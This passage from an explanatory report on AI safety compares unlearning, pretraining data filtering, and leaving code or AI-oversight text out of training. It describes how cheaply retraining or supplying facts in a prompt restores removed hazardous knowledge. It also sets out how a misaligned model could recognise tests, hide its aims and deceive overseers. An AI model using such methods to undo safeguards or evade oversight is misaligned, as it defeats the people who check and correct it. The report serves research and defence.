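That ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, while guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. Still, most of the knowledge had survived. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain domain fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

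The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning. Two of the three methods removed most of these, with recovery rates below 35%. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they added by fine-tuning therefore probably overestimate how well their methods would remove knowledge from pretraining.

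A model could still pass Deeb and Roger's test without having lost anything, for example if it hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into hundreds of independent facts.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly why good test results can be misleading. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on only the English text. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. A tester who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that neither model knew Korean. But when the researchers retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with models that had to keep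 addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The difference came from the starting weights, because the new network had no Korean left over from earlier training.

That suggested a remedy in which a developer unlearns a subject in the usual way and then distils the unlearned model into a new network. The new network learns the abilities that appear in the unlearned model's outputs, but not the hidden ones. In some of the experiments, networks made this way resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the initial unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU gave a poor starting point, with 62% accuracy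 on addition and subtraction compared with 80% for the best method, and distilling the RMU model produced a less durable result.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise, which they call UNDO. They damage the unlearned model instead of replacing it, then train it to imitate its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+m\,s\,N$$

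where *N* is random noise, *s* is the size of the noise, and *m* runs from 0, which leaves the model intact, to 1, which replaces all its weights with noise. A higher *m* makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as perfect filtering and used 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining. They didn't test whether a longer repair would have restored the score. The method is most attractive to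 companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones, because they can add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

### Retraining a filtered model

A filtered model has less hidden knowledge to recover, so retraining should take longer. Rathi and Radford tested this on the models they had trained with medical text filtered out. They retrained these models, and an unfiltered model unlearned with RMU, on medical articles until each predicted such text as well as an ordinary unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The one trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. A mediocre filter may therefore be hardly more durable than unlearning.

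Before retraining, the RMU model was considerably worse at medical text than the filtered models, so a developer who compared only those scores would have chosen the least durable method. The gap in durability was also wider for larger models.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer test on larger models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to filter knowledge related to biological weapons out of the training data. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. Because the blocklist cleared more than 90% of documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

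For their strongest filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining collection and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that contained more specialist text. For a weaker version, they used the classifier in the final stage only and removed 4.96% of the documents there. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens.

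The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version of the WMDP questions. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering suppressed the dangerous knowledge somewhat less well than circuit breaking, a technique related to RMU that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

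Retraining reversed that order. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on text about the forbidden subjects for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models improved but still finished well below the unfiltered model.

Filtering also held up when the researchers retrained the models on unrelated encyclopedia text. The filtered models did no better on the subject than before, while circuit breaking soon stopped working. A company could therefore accidentally remove a circuit-breaking safeguard by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own invoices.

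The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about biological threats. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so their models were weak by commercial standards, and a stronger model might relearn faster.

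### The price of retraining

The 305 million tokens in this test are about 0.06% of the tokens used to pretrain the models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such retraining run costs about $50 in computing, and concludes that anyone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the filtered models had not caught up when it ended. But continuing would have cost little, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could almost certainly run thousands.

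They expect the training text to be the harder thing to obtain. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create and cover fairly harmless subjects that researchers use in place of dangerous ones. Collecting the dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

Filtering therefore protects an open-weight model best when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. It protects much less in a subject like medicine, where an attacker can download millions of articles.

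### Supplying the missing information

An attacker can supply the missing information in a prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked the filtered models each question with and without the summary that contained the answer. They did well when they had the summary, so filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to understand a text about it.

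Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models treated this way often failed even when given the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against a wider range of attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the summary with the questions.

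O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness, arguing that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for the information directly. That argument applies well to a chatbot that repeats what it finds, but much less well to an agent, which can carry out long technical work for somebody who has the information but not the time or skill to use it.

O'Brien has since come to think that the paper presented filtering too favourably. The measurements stand, but O'Brien considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and wants developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject when someone supplies the facts.

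For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The developer could keep the withheld knowledge in a separate database and connect the filtered model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Inferring what the developer left out

Even if a developer removes every training document that states a dangerous fact, the remaining documents may contain hints, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures, that together imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can put such hints together during training.

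In one experiment, researchers invented names for five real cities and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between these cities and other places. For example, one statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres. No statement gave a city's real name, and the researchers used only places at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour. After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each city, they asked it in ordinary language which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model could often tell that City 50337 was Paris.

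The researchers found the same kind of inference in other tasks. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers could sometimes write the function connecting them, although no training example had required a definition. They did this without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did worse, which suggests it had inferred the hidden facts during training and stored them in its weights.

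The inference was unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns. The conditions were also favorable, with thousands of clean examples about a handful of hidden facts. In real training data, hints about a dangerous procedure would be fewer, more varied and mixed with errors. A model that infers that a city is Paris can also use everything it already knows about Paris, whereas a filtered model has no such knowledge of the missing subject.

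Still, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and both are far behind the models of late 2026. A developer who relies on filtering should expect this route to get easier as models improve, though these results don't show how quickly. Filtering out the hints as well would mean removing much of ordinary science.

Current models can also reason step by step before they answer, which gives them another chance to reconstruct what they never read. Rathi and Radford see one advantage in this, because a model that has to work out a dangerous procedure from basic principles will write a lot about it first, giving a filter on the deployed model more text in which to detect the problem. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

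### Genome and protein models

Biological models already in use provide a test of filtering. Evo 2, the open-weight genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. At first it was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, which its developers took as evidence that the exclusion had worked.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes excluded from its original training and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version on several related species of virus and tested it on a species they had held back. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back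 species' genome about as well as it predicted the harmless sequences from its original training.

Restoring the ability was harder using only more distant relatives. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the level above species, 1,000 steps of retraining in one virus family improved the model's predictions by about 20%, but they were still worse than for harmless sequences. In another family, even 2,000 steps did not significantly improve them. An attacker would therefore need examples from fairly close relatives of the virus of interest, but not from the virus itself.

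Wei and colleagues also measured how well the model ranked mutations by their effect, on a scale where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means a perfect ranking. Retraining raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

Wei and colleagues got nearly the same result, 0.159, without retraining Evo 2. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the laboratory results from the model's internal activity, to a few thousand measured mutations. They conclude that Evo 2 had picked up relevant knowledge despite the filter, presumably from the genomes that remained, much as a model can infer that City 50337 is Paris.

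The probe's score overstates the genome model's knowledge, however. The same kind of probe scored about 0.10 when fitted to Llama, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Roughly two thirds of the result was therefore achievable without a genome model, probably because the probe learned something from the measured mutations themselves. All of these scores are also low, and Wei and colleagues describe the recovered abilities as modest and not readily exploitable for harm.

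No version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so these experiments can't show how much ability the filter removed or whether retraining restored all of it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports this comparison for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it does in language models. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

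The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. For several other families, the change was close to zero or too uncertain to interpret. A developer who looked only at the average might believe that the filter worked for viruses where it had little effect.

Retraining on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance in models of every size. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which cost 47 to 79 dollars. By the usual estimate of training compute, that is less than half a percent of what its pretraining required. Larger models took more retraining, while the smallest recovered almost immediately. If that trend continues, filtering will delay recovery for longer in larger models, but the delay so far is very short.

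Public databases already contain many of the sequences excluded from the training data of protein and genome models, so these models lack the protection that O'Brien and colleagues hoped scarce data would give language models. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judges in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering such models slows or deters misuse but does not block it. A lack of machine learning skill has also hindered attackers, but GovAI warns that language models can now help people remove the safeguards.

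## Leaving code out of the training data

A developer who removes all code from the training data gives up much more than one who removes virology, and so needs a stronger reason. Millions of people use models to write software, while few need a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. Code also typically makes up 10 to 30% of the text used to pretrain a general model, according to Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*.

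Code is left out because programming is useful for many dangerous things. AI systems are software, so a model that can't program can do little to improve them. It also can't easily break into computers, because an attacker usually has to understand a program to find its flaws and write another program to exploit them. Nor can it build its own tools. Suppose an operator lets an agent run programs and use the internet but gives it no tool for sending email. An agent that can program may write one, while an agent that can't will get almost no use from its permission to run programs.

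### The warning against teaching AI to code

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, gave a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The first rule was "Don't teach it to code" because, Tegmark wrote, this "facilitates recursive self-improvement". The list also advised against connecting the AI to the internet, letting other people's programs use it, and starting an arms race. Tegmark called these rules conventional past wisdom and wrote that the AI industry had broken all of them.

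Tegmark made the same point that month on a podcast, transcribed in Tegmark and Fridman's *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*. Tegmark said that safety researchers had warned for many years that teaching an AI to write code was one of the most dangerous things anyone could do with it. He credited Yudkowsky with the warning about connecting AI to the internet, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell with another about teaching AI human psychology, but he named nobody for the warning about code, so it is hard to tell how many researchers had given it.

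The idea of recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Tegmark quotes. Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Being able to program would let an AI system carry out such improvements as well as suggest them.

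Tegmark's earlier book *Life 3.0* opens with a story about this, which the review *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* summarises. A small team builds a system with one task, programming AI systems. It starts out worse than people at this, but after redesigning its own software four times in five hours it is better than they are, and it can then teach itself every other human skill. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how fast this could happen, but it shows why a developer can't make a system safe just by making it narrow. A system that could only program AI would be narrower than most chat assistants and potentially much more dangerous.

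### AI-written code and the pace of AI research

Developers ignored the warning, so there is now some evidence about its premise. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

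Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

But 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress, because researchers also have to decide what to try, find chips to run it on and wait for the results. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

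By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). His statement is hard to reconcile fully with the October one. The October statement cites measurements and his was a remark in an interview, but newer models may also have become more helpful in between.

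The evidence supports a weak form of Tegmark's premise. Models play a large part in building their successors because they can program, though it is unclear how much this speeds up development. A model trained without code would lose most of that role. It could still suggest experiments for people or other models to program, so the restriction would slow its contribution rather than end it.

This argument applies mainly to the strongest models at the leading companies. An invoice reader that can't program doesn't slow down AI research, because nobody would have used it for that anyway.

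### Attacks on computers

The evidence on hacking is more dramatic. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on how the two OpenAI models did against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the report, the network's design had been through a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

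GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

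The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The test therefore shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do if its safeguards fail, but not that a member of the public could use it to break into a real company. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

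Other tests found a similar jump between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because of this ability. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model found two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about and used them in an attack.

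None of these tests included a model trained without code, so they don't measure how much safer such a model would be. It would probably have failed them, since even GPT-5.6 Sol, which can program, never got into Zero Energy. But many attacks begin by deceiving a person. A model trained without code could still write a convincing email asking an employee for a password, and a criminal could use the model alongside hacking tools other people had written.

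### Leaving out only the knowledge of attacks

A developer worried mainly about hacking could keep ordinary code and remove only the material on attacks, such as records of flaws in particular programs, methods for exploiting them, ways around operating system protections, and instructions for hacking tools. This material is fairly self-contained, and most users never need it. People who do, such as security testers, could use a specialist model. If current models need many examples to learn something, the filter wouldn't have to catch everything.

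One objection is that a model that knows nothing about security will write insecure programs. Suppose the company asks such a model to build the website where suppliers look up their invoices. The site might be open to SQL injection but work normally for honest suppliers, so the company might not notice. Some mistakes of this kind let criminals take over the computer that runs the site and use it to attack others.

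A well-designed model might warn users that it can't write secure code, but a user in a hurry could ignore the warning. Leaving all code out of the training data avoids this problem, because a model that can't program won't produce a program that seems to work.

A good reply to this objection is that writing secure programs and attacking them require largely different knowledge. A programmer has to know about common mistakes such as injection, and the AI developer can leave that material in the training data. But operating systems apply many protections automatically, such as placing a program at an unpredictable position in memory, and most programmers never need to know how attackers get around them. They also don't need a list of the flaws that researchers found in other people's software last year, but an attacker can use that list against anyone who hasn't installed the fixes.

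The reply works well for developers of ordinary websites and less well for operating system developers, who have to understand the attacks they defend against. Recent models have also weakened the case for this kind of filter, because a model that can find new flaws by reading a program depends less on descriptions of old ones. GPT-6 Astra's discoveries don't settle whether the filter would work, since OpenAI hasn't shown that a model trained without security material could make them. But a developer who keeps code in the training data has to expect that a capable enough model might work out some attacks for itself.

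Filtering security material also does nothing about recursive self-improvement, since writing the software that trains a model requires very little knowledge of hacking.

### What a model loses without code

Many developers believe that code teaches a model to reason, even about subjects other than software. If so, removing code would make a model worse at much more than programming. To test this belief, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (*To Code, or Not To Code?*, 2024). Compared with training on text alone, their best method of adding code raised scores by 8.2% for reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% for world knowledge, and it raised programming scores 12-fold.

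These are relative increases, and the actual scores give a different impression. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the smaller models. The programming tests required models to write short Python functions. The final stage was a short period of further training on high-quality material, a fifth of which was code.

| Training | Reasoning | World knowledge | Programming |
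|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Text only, plus final stage | 54.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Half code, then mostly text, plus final stage | 54.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 |

The first two rows give the published increases. Early code helped the model answer four more of every hundred reasoning questions, and the 12-fold improvement in programming raised its share of correct programs from almost zero to about one in twenty.

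After the final stage, the model that had started with text alone was less than a point behind in reasoning and slightly ahead in knowledge. A developer can therefore leave code out of most of the training with little loss in performance. The effect of leaving it out of the final stage too is less clear. Aryabumi and colleagues tried this on a model that had already learned from code, and its reasoning didn't improve, while a final stage with code raised it by 3.6%.

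The third row also shows a risk for filtering. The final stage of training included 8 billion tokens of code, less than 2% of the model's total training data, and this raised its programming score from 0.4 to 4.4. The model in the second row scored only slightly higher after training on 120 billion tokens of code. In models of this size, a small amount of good code late in training improved programming scores nearly as much as a large amount earlier on.

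In a simpler experiment, the share of code stayed the same throughout training. A model trained on 25% code was 3.4% better at reasoning than one trained on no code, but 3.4% worse on world knowledge. A model trained on 75% code was 31% worse on world knowledge.

#### Replacing text or adding to it

When the amount of training data is fixed, each token of code replaces a token of text. A model might then learn less about the world because it was trained on less text, and not because the code did any harm. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text, using models with 374 million parameters. In one set of models, code replaced up to 90% of 132 billion tokens of text. In the other, every model was trained on all 132 billion tokens of text plus up to an equal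 amount of code.

Training on code improved performance on some tasks, whether the code replaced text or was added to it. One task was to translate a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula that represents who ate what and where the cake was. The test sentences combined familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. As the share of code rose from 0 to 100%, the trend line for accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when code replaced text. When code was added, the trend line rose by 16.5 points over the same range, but none of those mixtures was more than half code, so the measured gain was about half that. Arithmetic also improved, especially with long numbers, although the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code when code replaced text.

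More code made the models worse at other tasks in both settings. These included turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker was implying, identifying the shared meaning of related words, and recalling general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. The loss of text can't fully explain this, because the models got worse even when they were trained on just as much text as before. Petty and colleagues suspect that a larger share of code makes a model less sensitive to the patterns of ordinary language.

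The study also examined a large collection of tasks together. On the multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code in the training data significantly improved the results that were already best and made results more variable, but it didn't significantly change the average. A model trained without code would lose some skills and gain others.

#### A larger study

Zhao and colleagues removed standalone programs from a collection of 10 trillion training tokens and filled the space with more of everything else. Surprisingly, the model trained with these programs scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, on average, than the model trained without them. The gap was small or absent on school-level problems and widest on some of the hardest tests. It was 47% on one set of olympiad problems.

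Part of this gap probably comes from the replacement text, because some of it was mathematics. But a developer who removes code can choose the same replacement, so the comparison is still fair for someone planning a model with a fixed training budget.

The result is less helpful for anyone who wants a model that can't program at all, because Zhao and colleagues kept documents that mix code with explanation, such as scientific notebooks and answers on programming websites. They argue that earlier studies counted some of this material as code, and that it, not the programs, improved reasoning. An experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues is consistent with this. When they replaced 15% of a code-only collection with notebooks, discussions and similar material, the model's reasoning improved by 6.3% and its programming got worse.

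A safety-minded developer would also have to remove the mixed documents, because they explain how to program. If Zhao and colleagues are right, losing those documents would harm a model's reasoning most. Their study shows that removing pure programs weakens a model only slightly, but it doesn't show how much removing all code would weaken it.

Smaller pieces of evidence are also mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models whose training data was 25, 35 or 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code scored lower on reasoning about physical situations and somewhat higher on reasoning about social ones. Some effects reversed in models of a different size, so these results may not hold for the largest models.

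*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned 14 existing models and found that including code gave the best result on 64% of ordinary language tasks. Two of the four treatments it compared included code, so chance alone would give about 50%. For mathematics and understanding code, the figure was a more convincing 86%.

### Replacing what code teaches

A developer may be able to get some of code's benefits from other material. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the orderly structure of code, then used it to find mathematical texts with a similar structure, typically long solutions with indented steps and separate cases. When these texts replaced ordinary mathematics in the training data, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, though they fell on easy problems.

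*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes small models trained first on abstract exercises, such as sorting, and then on ordinary data. A small number of these exercises made the models better at predicting text, but also better at learning code. If a developer trained a code-free model on these exercises and then published its weights, the exercises might help an attacker teach the model to program.

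Leaving out code can also make a model worse at using tools. When a language model calls a tool, it usually writes something that looks like a line of code, with brackets, quotation marks and labelled values. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on prose starts at a disadvantage, because such sequences are rare outside code. Code also provides billions of examples of correctly matched brackets.

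The disadvantage may be fairly easy to correct for a fixed task. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the output format they wanted, and the ones trained on code were generally no better at balancing brackets. The developer of the invoice reader could likewise fine-tune a code-free model on several thousand correct ledger entries. Or the model could write each value on its own line, and a short script could format them correctly. An agent that must use hundreds of unfamiliar tools would be much harder to build this way.

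### Removing code thoroughly

Code in its pure form is easier to filter out than virology because it is easier to recognise. Aryabumi and colleagues removed nearly all the code from a training collection just by leaving out GitHub, where programmers share their work, and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. This reduced the collection from 627 billion tokens to 503 billion. Models trained on the rest solved almost none of the programming problems they were tested on.

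Those models were so small that they would have programmed badly in any case. A larger model can learn more from the code that remains in textbooks, news articles and personal websites. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their text probably contained some code, although the text's creators had tried to remove it. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), three sources labelled as code made up about a quarter of a collection used in the later stages of training. When the researchers left those sources out of the data they mixed into a later round of mathematics training, the model's coding accuracy was 18.65%, compared with 16.51% when they included them. The model had probably learned to program earlier, so this is only weak evidence about removing code from the start. The researchers also point out that the other sources could still contain code.

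The developer also has to decide what counts as code. A spreadsheet formula is a very small program. A web page's formatting instructions look like code but can't do much by themselves, and step-by-step instructions for a statistical analysis may teach the logic of programming without containing any code. For the invoice reader, the developer could remove spreadsheet formulas and keep tables of numbers, because the system needs to read tables but not write formulas.

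If the model is open-weight, the restriction will probably not last long, because anyone can download billions of tokens of free code and retrain the model on them. Aryabumi and colleagues' final training stage suggests that a modest amount of code would greatly improve the model's coding. Nobody has measured how much retraining a large code-free model would need before it could attack a network, a task that is certainly harder than writing short Python functions.

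### Software that AI makes safer

Models that can program also help defenders. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to take experts years, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

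A proof that a computer can check is written in a kind of code, so a model trained without code couldn't write one. Tegmark has also come to see code as a means of making AI safe. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can formally verify and then use instead of the network.

These benefits are a strong reason not to remove code from every model's training data, but they give little reason to train an invoice reader on code. Once one model has proved that a library is secure, everyone who uses the library benefits, including companies whose own models can't program. Defenders need some capable programming models, and it would help if attackers had less access to them.

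### Where a code-free model is practical

The table compares the three choices for a developer who is planning a new model.

| | No code | Code without attack methods | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Almost none | Yes, perhaps with more security flaws | Yes |
| Improving AI systems | Can suggest ideas | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking computers | Mainly by deceiving people | Harder, but the model may discover flaws | Yes |
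| Defending computers | General advice | Can fix ordinary mistakes | Can find flaws and prove security |
| Difficulty of filtering | Pure code is easy to find, mixed documents are not | Attack and defence use similar language | None |
| Suitable work | Reading, translating and summarising documents | Ordinary programming | Security and AI research |

A code-free model is most practical when it only has to handle language and ordinary software can do the rest. It could read invoices, translate contracts, summarise meetings or answer customers' questions about a delivery. The evidence suggests it would do this work about as well as a similar model trained on code, and possibly better where the work depends on factual knowledge. It would be a poor choice for analysing data, which usually requires writing short programs, or for an agent that has to use whatever tools it comes across.

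No developer appears to have released a code-free general model as a safety measure. Aryabumi, Petty and their colleagues trained text-only models to find out what code contributes, but Aryabumi's team notes that it didn't study the effect on safety. Roland and colleagues came closer by confining cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp to modules that they could switch off, but they didn't try to remove programming as a whole. Anthropic reduced the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 but kept its ability to write software.

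General developers have good reason to keep code in their training data, since many of their customers want it and they use it so much themselves. A company that supplies only document-reading systems has less to lose by leaving it out, and could still get AI-written code from a separate programming model. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that ordinary text helps small coding models when code is scarce, but that large ones predict code best when they train on code alone. A model trained only on code might be bad at understanding requests, though, so in practice the programming model would need some text. It could write the invoice system's scripts once, for a person to check, and the code-free model could then read the invoices every day without being able to change the scripts.

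## Leaving out what a model could learn about AI and its own training

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed training models without text about how developers train AI systems and check them for bad behaviour, or machine learning research in general. The aim was to make it harder for a misaligned system to deceive the people overseeing it. Far fewer people would miss a model's knowledge of how AI systems are trained and checked than its ability to code, which millions want.

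### Millidge's proposal

Suppose a system has aims that its developers would reject, and hides them by behaving well during tests. It has to know that it is an AI in training, and that its developers will probably retrain it or switch it off if they discover its aims. It also has to know what behaviour they want, roughly how they check for problems, and how to tell a test from real use. Millidge argued that a system could learn most of this from the internet but couldn't work it out from a small amount of unrelated data. Without that knowledge, it would probably reveal its aims by mistake.

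*Taken out of context* (2023) describes how such knowledge could spoil a safety test. Training data includes academic papers, code and social media posts about how developers test language models. A model that has learned from them might recognise a test and pass it without being safe, and nobody would notice. However, the model may need a sophisticated understanding of the documents to use them in this way.

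The simplest version of Millidge's proposal removes from the training data LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety, and all machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. Millidge guessed that this would catch about 80% of the relevant material, and preferred removing too much to removing too little. A more selective developer could use a language model to find text on a few sensitive topics, such as plans for testing whether a model is deceptive. Some authors already mark their documents with a canary string, a distinctive code that developers can search for, but this protects only documents whose authors know about canary strings.

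Millidge expected large gains in safety with almost no loss of general ability. The two websites make up a tiny part of a collection of trillions of tokens, and developers already discard good text for legal reasons. Millidge was less sure about leaving out the machine learning papers, because they might improve a model's reasoning, but thought developers should accept the loss if there was one.

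The proposal did not include experiments. More recently, O'Brien and three colleagues from the AI safety organisations Geodesic Research and Redwood Research pretrained models with and without information about undermining oversight. The models trained without it knew much less about the subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Developers can therefore remove at least some of this knowledge without removing much else. It is harder to test whether lacking this knowledge would stop a capable system from deceiving its overseers.

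### Knowledge and expectations

Some people want to filter text about AI for a different reason. Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by telling it that it is an AI assistant. If the AI systems described in its training text often lie to people or resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

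Leaving documents out of training data can limit what a model is able to do, by denying it knowledge, or alter what it is inclined to do, by changing its expectations of how AIs behave. A developer would remove different documents for each purpose. A novel about a murderous computer depicts a badly behaved AI but contains almost nothing about how companies test their models. A technical description of a monitoring method may help a model avoid detection even if it depicts no bad behaviour. An essay on how a future AI might deceive its developers could affect both the model's abilities and its inclinations.

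A developer can fail to keep a model ignorant and still succeed in shaping how it expects to behave. A model that works out the missing facts can know that an AI system might deceive people without expecting to do so itself. The developer can also change its expectations by adding text about well-behaved AI, which does not keep the model ignorant.

### Training on good and bad examples of AI

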